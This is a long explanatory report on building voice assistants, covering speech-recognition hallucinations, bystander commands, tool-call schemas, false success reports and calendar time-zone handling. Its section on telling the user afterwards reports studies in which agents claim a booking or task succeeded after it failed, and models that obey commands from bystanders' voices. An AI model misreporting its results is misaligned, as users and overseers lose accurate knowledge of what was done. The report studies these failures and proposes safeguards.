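*Voice-Light* (2026) compared detectors that judge when a user has finished speaking. It set three targets: cut off at most 5% of unfinished turns, detect at least 70% of finished ones, and decide within 0.8 seconds in 95% of cases. None of the detectors met all three.

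Speech-to-speech models can also act before the user has finished speaking. In the 100 recordings from Lin and colleagues, the rate of early tool calls ranged from 10.8% for GPT-Realtime to 41.6% for Grok, which often stayed silent while it worked. Because an early calendar lookup does no harm but an early booking might, a developer can let the assistant start lookups quickly and make it wait another second or two before it books anything.

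### Text that nobody said

Speech recognisers sometimes write fluent sentences when there is no speech, which researchers call hallucination. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short interview recordings through OpenAI's Whisper in spring 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers classed 38% of these as harmful, for example because they described violence or included invented names and health conditions. After a real sentence about a ball going through a window, Whisper added a passage containing the words "I want you to give a dollar to me", which an assistant that can make payments might treat as a request.

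By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had caused the problem still did. But in newer tests, Whisper still produced text from audio without speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, 97% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate of 86.9% on its own set of non-speech sounds.

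Other published figures are lower. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites 40.3% from an earlier experiment. The rate depends on the type of sound, the length of the clip and what counts as output. When Zolkepli counted a lone full stop as output, the rate rose to 100% for all three kinds of clip. Word error rate can't measure these errors, because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero in these clips.

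According to Zolkepli, the part of Whisper that writes the transcript is itself a language model, so when the audio contains little usable information, it produces text that was common in its training. "Thank you for watching" is a typical result.

Koenecke and colleagues found no such inventions in services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, they compared the services on the 187 recordings where they already knew Whisper had failed, which favoured its competitors. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25–29% of files containing only noise. It also presents a rival model with a rate of 4.5%, so independent confirmation would be useful.

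The usual defence against invented text is a voice-activity detector, which keeps audio without speech away from the recogniser. Another is a filter that removes phrases the recogniser often invents, such as those listed in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), although it can also delete a phrase the user really said.

Retraining can also make a recogniser less likely to write words when nobody spoke, but it can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper that Zolkepli tested, retrained on Malay speech and non-speech sounds, wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips. It also recovered 41.1% of short phrases that people might really say, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli got a better balance by training models to leave out phrases when nobody spoke and keep the same phrases when somebody did. The best resulting model wrote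 words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices.

### Accuracy differs between speakers

An average error rate can hide very poor results for some users. In Zolkepli's tests, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a standard set of English audiobook readings, and 31.8% on real Malaysian speech, where people often switch languages within a sentence. Some of that gap comes from recording quality, but a developer who looked only at the first figure would greatly overestimate the product's accuracy in Kuala Lumpur.

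Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in 1.2% of recordings from people without it. Pauses probably explain part of the difference, since 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others. An assistant that treats a short silence as the end of a request would probably also interrupt speakers with aphasia more often.

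Accents can also have large effects, though the τ-Voice results showed that the size varies by model. Ray and Barres used five synthetic caller voices, and the gap between each system's best and worst voice was 15 to 28 points. The voice that worked best with GPT-Realtime-2 and Grok was not the best one for Gemini. None of the systems checked its answers more often with the voice it handled worst.

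### Commands from other people

An assistant can transcribe speech perfectly and still make a mistake by acting on words from the television or another guest at the table. Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, built VG-Bench to test whether models that take in audio know when to do nothing. In 400 of its 1,018 items, one voice starts a session, and then either the same voice or a different, more distant one gives an identically worded command. The model should act only if the command comes from the voice that started the session, and otherwise stay silent.

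All six models did poorly at ignoring bystanders' commands. The best, Kimi-Audio, ignored only 14% of them, and it chose the right tool for only 53% of the user's own commands. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the user's commands but ignored only 1% of the bystanders'. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored 7% of the bystanders' commands.

Another 223 recordings contain people talking to themselves, for example planning aloud or quoting someone. Gemini did best, correctly staying silent in 68.6% of them. In the remaining 395, a speaker says one thing to the assistant and another to a person nearby. No model responded only to the part meant for the assistant more than 41% of the time.

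Training helped a lot. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on similar examples, it ignored 73 of 80 bystander commands (91.3%) and still chose the right tool for every command from the user. But it did this partly by rejecting distant voices, and when the bystander sounded as close as the user, it ignored only 35–50% of the bystander's commands. A second version, trained to rely less on distance, ignored 66–83% of these, but its accuracy on a separate set of tool-use tasks fell from 90% to 83%.

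Zhang and colleagues made the two-voice items with synthetic speech and checked only the name of the tool, so behaviour in a real kitchen may differ. In a cascade, the language model receives only the words, so the system has to check who is speaking before it makes the transcript, or attach the result of that check to the transcript. Little evidence shows how well this protects real accounts. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, found that only 2 of 26 tests involving several people checked what had changed in an outside system.

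### Comparing the remedies

Giving a language model several candidate transcripts requires no effort from the user, but it fixes little so far. Parashar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the five best transcripts of noisy speech and asked it to work out the correct one. Word errors fell by 5–6%. Always picking the best of the five would have cut them by 27–28%, so the model often missed correct words that were on the list. It also can't tell from context whether a user's limit is fifteen or fifty pounds.

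**Vocabulary hints.** A developer can give the recogniser a list of likely words, such as the names in the user's contacts. Whisper accepts such hints for words it often gets wrong. They should help with "Priya" but not with "fifty", because "fifty" and the number it is confused with are both already common words. A hint can also make the recogniser mistake a similar-sounding name for one on the list. The medication results from Ray and Barres suggest that hints are worth testing, because the medication names came from a fixed list that the agents never received.

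**Targeted questions.** The assistant can ask about only the part it is unsure of, instead of asking the user to repeat everything. PARDON, a system from Parashar and colleagues, would ask what the user said between "under" and "pounds". A language model then changes only those words. On the meeting recordings, this removed 23% of word errors when synthetic speech supplied the answers and 16% when the answers came from the speakers' own close microphones. It took roughly five interruptions a minute, which would be intolerable in a meeting, but a ten-second request might need only one question.

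PARDON picks the words that a repetition is most likely to fix, whether or not they affect the task. An assistant should also consider each word's role in the request, and results from Wang and colleagues suggest prioritizing negations, numbers and names. Parashar and colleagues warn that people with under-represented accents may be asked to repeat words more often, which would make the assistant more tiresome for users it already serves badly.

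**Read-back and spelling.** In a read-back, the assistant repeats a captured value so the user can confirm or correct it. In the calls from Ray and Barres, the systems repaired only 24–37% of the errors they checked. Some kept the wrong value after the customer had corrected it, and others replaced it with a new wrong one. Among the 347 values that were wrong at first, the share that ended up right was 10% for those with no check, 26% with a read-back, 24% with spelling and 35% with both. The agents chose when to check and may have checked harder values more often, so these figures could understate the benefit of checking.

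A fixed routine works better than leaving the decision to the model. Ray and Barres told the agents to ask for the value, have it spelled or read it back, correct any errors, get confirmation and only then save it. This raised success across all three conditions by 14–31 percentage points, to 37–54%, and added 21–28 seconds to a call. The results were still inconsistent. GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning level passed about 75% of the tasks in each of three runs under normal conditions, but only 51.5% of the tasks were passed in all three runs.

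Read-backs may work less well with real users than with the simulated customer, which received the agent's words as text and so couldn't mishear them. About 2–4% of the agents' spoken lines had a clear defect, such as a missing or mispronounced word, so a person might confirm a value that the assistant had said wrongly. As a simple precaution, the assistant can say a number and then its digits, as in "fifty, five zero."

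The assistant can show a transcript of the request on a screen. Reading is quicker than listening, and the user can see the difference between £15 and £50 and check the spelling of a name. A transcript only helps if the user looks at it, so it can't be used while driving or for much of cooking. Neither Ray and Barres nor Parashar and colleagues tested it, so its effect is uncertain.

The next table gives a judgement of how each remedy would handle four errors in the dinner request.

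| Remedy | "Fifteen" for "fifty" | Missing "not" | Wrong spelling of "Priya" | Request cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate transcripts | Unlikely to help | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Vocabulary hints | No | No | Yes, if she is in the contacts | No |
| Targeted question | If the word gets a low score | If the system detects a gap | If the name gets a low score | No |
| Spelling | Yes, digit by digit | No | Yes | No |
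| Read-back | Yes, if the user notices | Only if it mentions Luigi's | Often not, as spellings can sound alike | Yes, if the user notices |
| Screen | Yes, if the user looks | Yes, if the user looks | Yes, if the user looks | Yes, if the user looks |

The full routine is too slow to use on every value. At 21–28 seconds each, checking the date, time, party size, deposit and two names separately would take two to three minutes. A single read-back covers most of them: "Four people on Friday the 15th of January at 7:15 in the evening, anywhere except Luigi's, with a deposit under fifty, five zero, pounds. Is that right?" The assistant can use spelling only for a name that doesn't match exactly one contact.

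When the assistant reads a request back to the user, it should take the details from the tool call it is about to make, because a read-back of the transcript would miss anything the language model changed afterwards. The user's "yes" confirms what the assistant heard, but it isn't yet approval to pay a particular restaurant.

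## Turning the request into an action

After transcribing the dinner request correctly, the assistant still has to convert it into instructions that a calendar or booking service can run.

### Intents and slots

Before language models, Siri and Alexa relied on intents. Each intent is one kind of request the assistant can handle, and a developer defines all of them in advance. In the trip planner example from Amazon's *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots*, the developer defines an intent called `PlanMyTrip` and writes sample phrases for it, such as "i want to travel from {fromCity} to {toCity} {travelDate}". The names in curly brackets are slots, which hold the details that change from one request to the next. Each slot has a type, such as a date or a US city, which determines how Alexa interprets the words that fill it.

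The assistant matches the user's words to an intent, fills in that intent's slots and runs its code. A `BookTable` intent with slots for party size, date and time would work well for "Book a table for four on Friday at seven fifteen". But the full dinner request also contains a banned restaurant, a message and a spending limit, and the developer would have to foresee all of them. If the intent had a slot for the restaurant but none for restaurants to avoid, the assistant could easily put "Luigi's" in the restaurant slot.

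When a request matches no intent, the failure is explicit. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Google's assistant entered a state called NO_MATCH in such cases, and Amazon introduced a "fallback intent" to handle them. The system can still match a request to the wrong intent, and Jeffress (2018), in *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests*, warns that the user may then get an unexpected response.

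### Tools and schemas

A language model doesn't need sample phrases. The developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts and the type of each one. This is a possible definition of the booking tool, in the format from OpenAI's *Function calling*:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "book_table",
  "description": "Find a restaurant and book a table.",
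  "strict": true,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "party_size": {"type": "integer"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "description": "Local date and time"},
      "time_zone": {"type": "string"},
      "exclude": {"type": ["array", "null"], "items": {"type": "string"},
                  "description": "Restaurants the user has ruled out"},
      "deposit_below": {"type": ["number", "null"],
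                        "description": "Deposit must be less than this, in GBP"}
    },
    "required": ["party_size", "start", "time_zone", "exclude", "deposit_below"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

For the dinner request, the model should make three tool calls, which the orchestrator runs one after another:

```
find_contact  {"name": "Priya"}

book_table    {"party_size": 4, "start": "2027-01-15T19:15",
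               "time_zone": "Europe/London", "exclude": ["Luigi's"],
               "deposit_below": 50}

create_event  {"title": "Dinner, Harbour Kitchen",
               "start": "2027-01-15T19:15", "end": "2027-01-15T21:15",
               "time_zone": "Europe/London", "guests": ["contact_112"]}
```

The identifier `contact_112` comes from the result of the first call, and the restaurant's name comes from the second. The orchestrator checks whether the user is free before it passes on a booking, so none of the three calls does this. OpenAI recommends merging steps that always go together and using ordinary code wherever it can do the job.

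This method handles unusual phrasing much better, as well as combinations of requests that no developer thought of. It has no built-in equivalent of NO_MATCH, though. If the user also wants flowers on the table and no tool can order them, the model has to detect this and report it to the user. It might instead call the closest matching tool, or skip the flowers. A developer can even accidentally remove the option of calling no tool, since OpenAI's "required" setting makes the model call at least one whatever the user said.

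### Whether to act at all

Models often handle requests that need a tool better than requests that don't. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted two text benchmarks into synthetic speech and gave them to seven models that accept audio. One benchmark, When2Call, has 300 requests. Some need a tool, and the rest call for a direct answer, a follow-up question or an admission that the assistant can't help. Qwen3-Omni responded correctly to 92.7% of the requests that needed a tool but only 43.9% of those that didn't. The figures were 74.1% and 58.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and 85.2% and 73.1% for GPT-Realtime-1.5.

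Suppose the user only asks, "Does Harbour Kitchen want a deposit for four on a Friday?" A model that acts too readily could call `book_table`, because the question contains most of the values the tool needs.

The other benchmark, Confetti, contributed 313 requests that all need a tool call. Its score covers both the choice of tool and the argument values. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest score with speech, 70.4%, but came fourth on When2Call. Laskar and colleagues also measured how much less accurate three of the models were with speech than with text.

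| Model | Original text | Speech | Transcript from a recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2% | 60.4% | 58.9% |

These models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with speech than with text, but even with text they were 27 to 38 points short of a perfect score. Most of their errors on this test therefore did not come from mishearing. The synthetic voices were clear, so the gap between speech and text would probably be wider with real callers. Some of the errors are debatable. When a user asked for a hotel in Portland, one model asked for the dates, and the benchmark marked this as wrong because its answer key listed an immediate search.

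Laskar and colleagues then looked at cases where a model made the right call from text but the wrong one from speech, and sorted them into four categories.

| Model | Wrong decision about using a tool | Wrong tool | Missing or invalid arguments | Wrong argument value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (229 cases) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 5.2% | 57.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (254) | 37.4% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 54.3% |
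| Qwen3-Omni (329) | 30.4% | 15.5% | 14.6% | 39.5% |

Wrong values are the largest category for all three models, as expected if they misrecognised a name or number. More surprisingly, a quarter to over a third of the cases involve the decision about using a tool, so better recognition of individual words might not fix them. The counts pool six combinations of synthesiser and voice, so one difficult request can appear up to six times.

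### Which tool

"Tell Priya" could mean sending a calendar invitation or a text message. If the assistant has tools for both and sends a text, Priya knows about the dinner but has nothing in her calendar. A long list of tools makes such mix-ups more likely, and OpenAI suggests offering the model fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn.

Strong models rarely differ much at this step. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests the language model in the middle of a cascade, using only text. Its 490 scenarios cover 49 phone agents in seven languages. Another language model plays the caller and is given details such as the caller's account number, but not the contents of the company's database. The simulated tools' responses depend on the values they receive, so a wrong value usually produces an error. A program checks the tool calls, one model judges whether the agent followed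 the scenario's rules, and a second judges the conversation without being told the task.

Six of the seven models earned between 82.3% and 88.7% of the available points for choosing the right operation, with more points given for important actions. But their overall scores span 24.4 points.

| Model | Actions, checked by a program | Task rules, judged by a model | Conversation, judged by a model | Overall |
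|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.2 | 82.7 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| electron | 70.8 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.3 | 64.8 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.5 | 59.0 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.2 | 62.2 | 36.3 | 49.5 |
| phonellm | 28.2 | 41.2 | 31.6 | 33.4 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash was the best at choosing operations but came third overall. The rest of the ranking is somewhat doubtful. GPT-5.6 Sol came first overall but only fifth on the actions that a program checked, so its lead comes from the scores given by Claude Opus 5, which did all the judging. Nobody has yet compared those scores with blind human ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the scenarios, which Mishra and colleagues then reviewed.

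The callers and tools were simulated, each model attempted each scenario once, and reasoning was turned off wherever the provider allowed this. Mishra and colleagues work for Smallest AI, a voice company with a commercial interest in how people evaluate these systems. The results on tool choice and argument values are more reliable than the overall ranking because they come from the program rather than the judges.

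### Which arguments

Across the same six models, correct argument values earned 64.9–78.1% of the available points, noticeably less than the choice of operation.

Suppose the user's contacts include Priya Nair, a colleague, and Priya Shah, a cousin who lives in Berlin. If `create_event` accepts any email address, the model can pick either one and produce a call that looks complete. The assistant could then make the correct restaurant booking but invite the colleague to a family dinner, and the user couldn't tell from the spoken reply because it mentions only "Priya".

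Models struggle with references like this even when the answer is available. Laskar and colleagues had language models rewrite the Confetti requests, replacing names, dates and numbers with phrases such as "this airport" or "that day" that the earlier conversation was supposed to make clear. With text input, Qwen3-Omni's score fell from 62.2% to 37.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 75.9% to 61.0%, losses several times larger than those from speech. With two Priyas, the conversation may not contain the answer, so a better model wouldn't necessarily help.

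A negation can also disappear at this step, even if the recogniser transcribed it correctly. Suppose the booking tool has a `restaurant` field but no `exclude` field. The model might enter "Luigi's" because that is the only restaurant the user named. Or it might leave the field empty, and the booking service could then choose Luigi's. Both calls have a valid format. There is little published evidence on how often this happens, because the negation tests by Wang and colleagues changed the transcript itself.

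### In what order

Mishra and colleagues open with the example of a caller who wants to move a parcel delivery. The speech recogniser gets one digit of the tracking number wrong. The model chooses the right tool, `reschedule_delivery`, but runs it with the wrong number and before the caller has agreed to the new date. The tool returns an error, and the model tells the caller that everything is confirmed. A test that checked only the tool's name would count this as a success.

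The order of the calls matters in the dinner request because the invitation depends on the booking. OpenAI's models can return several tool calls at once, which saves time when the calls are independent lookups. But if the model sends `book_table` and `create_event` together, Priya gets an invitation even if the booking fails. A developer can turn off parallel calls or have the orchestrator hold back any call that depends on an unfinished one.

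When an assistant chooses the right operation but still doesn't get the job done, the cause is probably often that it used wrong values or called the operation at the wrong time. In MTVA-Bench, the six stronger models earned only 42.4–73.3% of the points for reaching the state the caller had asked for.

### What to tell the user afterwards

Suppose the restaurant's system times out during the `book_table` call, but the assistant says, "Harbour Kitchen is booked for four." The user finds out on Friday evening that there is no booking.

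False reports like this are common among failed tasks. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families. In airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45–48% of failures. Since most tasks succeeded, false claims occurred in about 6% of all runs. The share of failures falsely reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

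Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark closer to a personal assistant's work, with simulated calendar, email and payment apps. Agents reported success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they reported a status. This figure may not apply to current products, because the models were older, such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out agents that always report success.

In many of the AppWorld cases, the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing and declared the task complete. It had no error message to report. Models seem to be much more honest when a tool clearly signals failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value or invented a reason for not giving one. With a typical deployment prompt, none of the responses were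 dishonest when the tool returned "status: error", but 45.3% were when it returned "status: ok" with the value blacked out.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes "silent ingestion", in which an agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it and builds an answer on it. When tools returned incomplete or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in a fabricated answer. By contrast, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times reported the failure honestly in 82.2% of cases. A booking site that returns "ok" with an empty reference number may therefore be more dangerous than one that crashes.

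Even a clear error doesn't always stop a model from inventing details. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) showed models a visible tool failure and found invented details in 0.8% to 28.3% of replies, depending on the policy for how the model should respond.

An assistant can also tell the user too little. In MTVA-Bench, GPT-5.2 made 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls without speaking, which a caller on a phone line would hear as silence. It also hung up without a word in 460 of the 461 conversations it ended.

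### Four safeguards

Strict schemas are the easiest safeguard to add. In strict mode, OpenAI constrains the model's output so that every tool call fits the schema. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that GPT-4o with this feature got a perfect score in OpenAI's own tests of complex schemas, while an older GPT-4 without it scored less than 40%. Those tests measured only format, and a call with `deposit_below` set to 15 fits the schema as well as one set to 50, whichever the user meant.

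Schema design can prevent more errors than strict mode does. An `exclude` field, for example, lets the model record a condition such as "not at Luigi's". Strict mode makes every field compulsory, so a developer should allow `null` in fields that the user may not mention, or the model will have to invent a value. OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for values that their code already has, such as an order number from an earlier menu.

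A contact lookup keeps the assistant from guessing which of the two Priyas the user means. The `find_contact` tool is ordinary code that returns every match, and `create_event` can reject any guest who isn't on that list. If there are two matches, the orchestrator holds the invitation until the user picks one. The lookup won't help if the user means a Priya who isn't in the contacts, or if the recogniser wrote "Freya" and the contacts also include a Freya.

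Somebody still has to ask the user which Priya to invite, and an assistant that asks about everything is tiresome. A reasonable rule is to ask when

p × C > q

where p is the chance that the likeliest reading is wrong, C is the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and q is the cost of the question to the user. The choice between two Priyas passes this test easily, because an invitation to the wrong person is embarrassing and hard to take back. "Seven fifteen" doesn't, since hardly anyone books dinner for the morning. The choice between a text and an invitation is uncertain, but a mistake there costs little.

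p is hard to estimate because a model's confidence in its own reading of a request may be wrong. It is safer to have the assistant ask the user whenever a fixed condition is met, such as two contacts matching the name in the request. Developers should also be careful with benchmarks like Confetti, which can penalise a model for asking a sensible question and so reward guessing.

The last safeguard is to compose the spoken result from the tool's reply. The orchestrator can allow the sentence "Harbour Kitchen is booked" only if the transaction agent has returned a reference such as HK-2093, and take the time and deposit from the same reply. Sethi and colleagues tested a simpler version by instructing the model to write a line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED before it answers. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, and a program can read the line and block a false claim. Most of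 this evidence comes from one model and simulated tools. Sethi and colleagues also suggest converting disguised failures into explicit errors before the model sees them. They haven't tested this, but it fits their results well.

A second language model that reads the transcript is a poor substitute. Advani tried five such judges with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept confidently worded claims. False claims were much rarer in telecom tasks, at 3% of failures (only 15 cases). Advani hypothesizes that this is because the simulated customer could check the result independently.

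For the dinner request, the contact lookup and the composed reply are the most worthwhile checks, because they require no extra effort from the user when all goes well. A booking reference shows only that the restaurant accepted a booking, which could still be for the wrong day. The reply should therefore include the details the assistant inferred. "I've invited Priya Nair" takes hardly any longer to say than "I've invited Priya", and it gives the user a chance to object if the assistant chose the wrong Priya.

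## Changing the calendar

Once it has picked the right Priya, the assistant has to add the dinner to two calendars set to time zones an hour apart. It has to work out the exact date, time and time zone before it saves the event, and check the stored event afterwards.

### How a calendar stores an event

Desruisseaux (2009), in *RFC 5545*, defines iCalendar, the text format in which calendar programs exchange events. A product may store its own data differently, but the fields are much the same. This is the dinner as an iCalendar event, with a reminder added:

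```
BEGIN:VEVENT
UID:dinner-2093@example.com
DTSTAMP:20270104T120000Z
DTSTART;TZID=Europe/London:20270115T191500
DTEND;TZID=Europe/London:20270115T211500
SUMMARY:Dinner\, Harbour Kitchen
ORGANIZER:mailto:user@example.com
ATTENDEE;RSVP=TRUE:mailto:priya.shah@example.com
BEGIN:VALARM
ACTION:DISPLAY
DESCRIPTION:Dinner\, Harbour Kitchen
TRIGGER:-PT1H
END:VALARM
END:VEVENT
```

`UID` is the event's permanent identifier, and `DTSTAMP` is a timestamp for the entry. Both are required, according to notes on the standard at Code Climate. If the user moves the dinner, the assistant should change the event with this `UID`, because creating a new event would leave the old one in both calendars.

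The event stores the guest as an email address, so it doesn't show that the user said "Priya". The reminder value, `-PT1H`, means one hour before the start, so the reminder moves whenever the event moves.

The start time can take three forms, and one of them gives Priya the wrong time.

| Form | Stored start | What Priya sees in Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Local time with a named zone | `TZID=Europe/London:20270115T191500` | 20:15, correct |
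| UTC, the world's reference time | `20270115T191500Z` | 20:15, correct |
| Local time with no zone ("floating") | `20270115T191500` | 19:15, an hour too early |

A floating time keeps the same clock reading wherever the person is. That suits a reminder to take a pill at eight every morning, but Desruisseaux warns that two guests in different time zones may attend a floating event at different times.

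iCalendar doesn't allow a local time with a numerical offset, such as `19:15+00:00`. Offsets are common in other formats, so a language model may well write one, and the calendar tool then has to convert it. An offset fixes a single moment but doesn't identify a place, so a program can't tell from it when the clocks will change.

### Working out the date and time

Suppose the user makes the dinner request on Monday 4 January 2027. The assistant needs seven steps to fill in the event, and each step depends on an assumption.

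| Step | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Get today's date | 4 January 2027 | The device's clock is right |
| Find the next Friday the fifteenth | 15 January 2027 | The user means the next one and has the weekday right |
| Choose morning or evening | 19:15 | The table is for dinner |
| Choose the time zone | Europe/London | The restaurant is in London |
| Convert to UTC | 19:15 UTC | London is on winter time |
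| Convert to Priya's time | 20:15 | Her calendar uses Berlin time |
| Choose an end time | 21:15 in London | Dinner takes two hours |

The user gave both a weekday and a day of the month, so the assistant can check one against the other. If the user had spoken on 5 October 2026, the next fifteenth would have been a Thursday. A program that looked for the next Friday the fifteenth would have skipped to January, but the user more likely meant Thursday the fifteenth or Friday the sixteenth. The assistant should ask which date the user meant.

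The assistant should take the time zone from the restaurant's address, not the phone. If the user makes the request from a hotel in New York and the assistant uses the phone's time zone, the dinner will appear in the calendar at 00:15 on Saturday, London time.

Ordinary code should do the date arithmetic. In *DateSAT*, Cui, Tiwari and Padhye (2026) asked several models whether a company could file a certain US tax election 500 days after first buying another company's stock. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna wrongly answered no. Larger models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, got it right but cost more and took much longer, which matters when a user is waiting for a spoken reply. Sonnet 5.5 got it right once it could pass the dates to a program that solves date constraints. This was a single, difficult question, so it doesn't show how often models get simpler dates wrong.

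Code can also get dates wrong. Cui and colleagues had ChatGPT write two short functions to check whether one date falls within 18 months of another. The functions agreed on ten thousand random pairs of dates but disagree about 31 March 2025 and 30 September 2026, because September has no 31st. Most date libraries round down in such cases, so one month after 31 January is 28 February, and one month before that is 28 January. A user who moves an appointment one month later and then one month earlier can therefore end up with a different date.

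### Events that repeat

Suppose the user also has a call with a colleague in New York every Tuesday at 15:00 London time. The calendar stores a first date and a recurrence rule:

```
DTSTART;TZID=Europe/London:20270105T150000
RRULE:FREQ=WEEKLY;BYDAY=TU
```

New York is usually five hours behind London, so the colleague joins at 10:00. In 2027 the US changes its clocks on 14 March and the UK on 28 March. Between those dates the gap is four hours, so the call is at 11:00 in New York. The effect depends on which time zone the assistant stored for the call.

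| Tuesday | Stored in London time | Stored in New York time | Stored in UTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | London 15:00, New York 10:00 | London 15:00, New York 10:00 | London 15:00, New York 10:00 |
| 16 and 23 March | London 15:00, New York 11:00 | London 14:00, New York 10:00 | London 15:00, New York 11:00 |
| 30 March | London 15:00, New York 10:00 | London 15:00, New York 10:00 | London 16:00, New York 11:00 |

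All three versions look right in January. The UTC version is the worst, because from 28 March the call is an hour late for both people until the clocks change back in autumn. The choice between the other two depends on whose clock the call should follow. The user said "15:00" in London, so London is a sensible default, but the colleague may have another meeting at 11:00 on those two Tuesdays. The assistant can check for this by listing the dates and times in both cities before it sends the invitation.

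Some repeats fall at times that don't exist. On 28 March, British clocks jump from 01:00 to 02:00, so there is no 01:30. Under RFC 5545 (Desruisseaux), programs schedule a single event at 01:30 using the offset from before the change, which puts it at 02:30 summer time. One passage of the RFC requires programs to ignore a repeat at a nonexistent time, but a later passage requires them to treat it like a single event. A nightly 01:30 reminder might therefore go off at 02:30 or not at all, depending on which rule the programmer followed.

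Dates that don't exist are a more common problem. If a user asks for a reminder to pay the rent "on the 31st of every month", a literal rule skips February, April, June, September and November. The user probably wants the last day of each month, which iCalendar can express as `BYMONTHDAY=-1`.

### Finding a free time

The restaurant fixed the time of the dinner, but often the assistant has to find a time itself. This is a constraint satisfaction problem. It has variables, such as the start and end of a meeting, a set of possible values for each variable, and constraints that the values must meet. Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *I Want It That Way*, add preferences by giving each candidate time a score:

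score(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + wₙfₙ(t)

Here t is a candidate time, f is 1 if that time meets a given condition and 0 if it doesn't, and w is that condition's weight. The program picks the time with the highest score.

Suppose the user wants an hour's call with Priya on Thursday 14 January. The user works in London from 9:00 to 17:00 and is busy from 10:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 15:00. Priya works the same hours in Berlin and is busy from 10:00 to 11:00 and from 16:00 to 17:00, Berlin time. In London time, she works from 8:00 to 16:00 and is busy from 9:00 to 10:00 and from 15:00 to 16:00. They are both free only from 12:00 to 14:00. The user would like to keep the lunch hour from 12:00 to 13:00 free (weight 2) and the call to end by 13:30 (weight 1).

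| Start, London time | Keeps lunch free (2) | Ends by 13:30 (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | No | Yes | 1 |
| 12:30 | No | Yes | 1 |
| 13:00 | Yes | No | 2 |

The program proposes 13:00, which is 14:00 in Berlin. If it had read Priya's calendar as London time, it would have found a slot at 9:00 that scores 3. Priya is in a meeting then, so the search would have produced a clash even though it worked correctly, because one of its constraints was wrong.

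Busy times and working hours are hard limits in this example, so the program removes any slot that breaks them before scoring the rest. If these limits were only weighted preferences, several minor preferences could outweigh a meeting the user can't miss. Lawless and colleagues handle this by ranking all the conditions and choosing weights so that a higher-ranked condition always outweighs those below it.

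Searching for a meeting time is fast. Lawless and colleagues found that a program could score every option, and that 100,000 candidate times with 10,000 conditions took under 10 seconds. Learning the conditions is harder. The researchers asked 64 employees of a large technology company to keep scheduling diaries, which covered 114 meetings. The first request left out the meeting's length 57% of the time and the time frame 28% of the time. Calendars also lacked relevant information, such as planned leave, picking up a child and colleagues' real working hours, so an empty slot is weak evidence that the person is free.

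### Should the language model choose the time?

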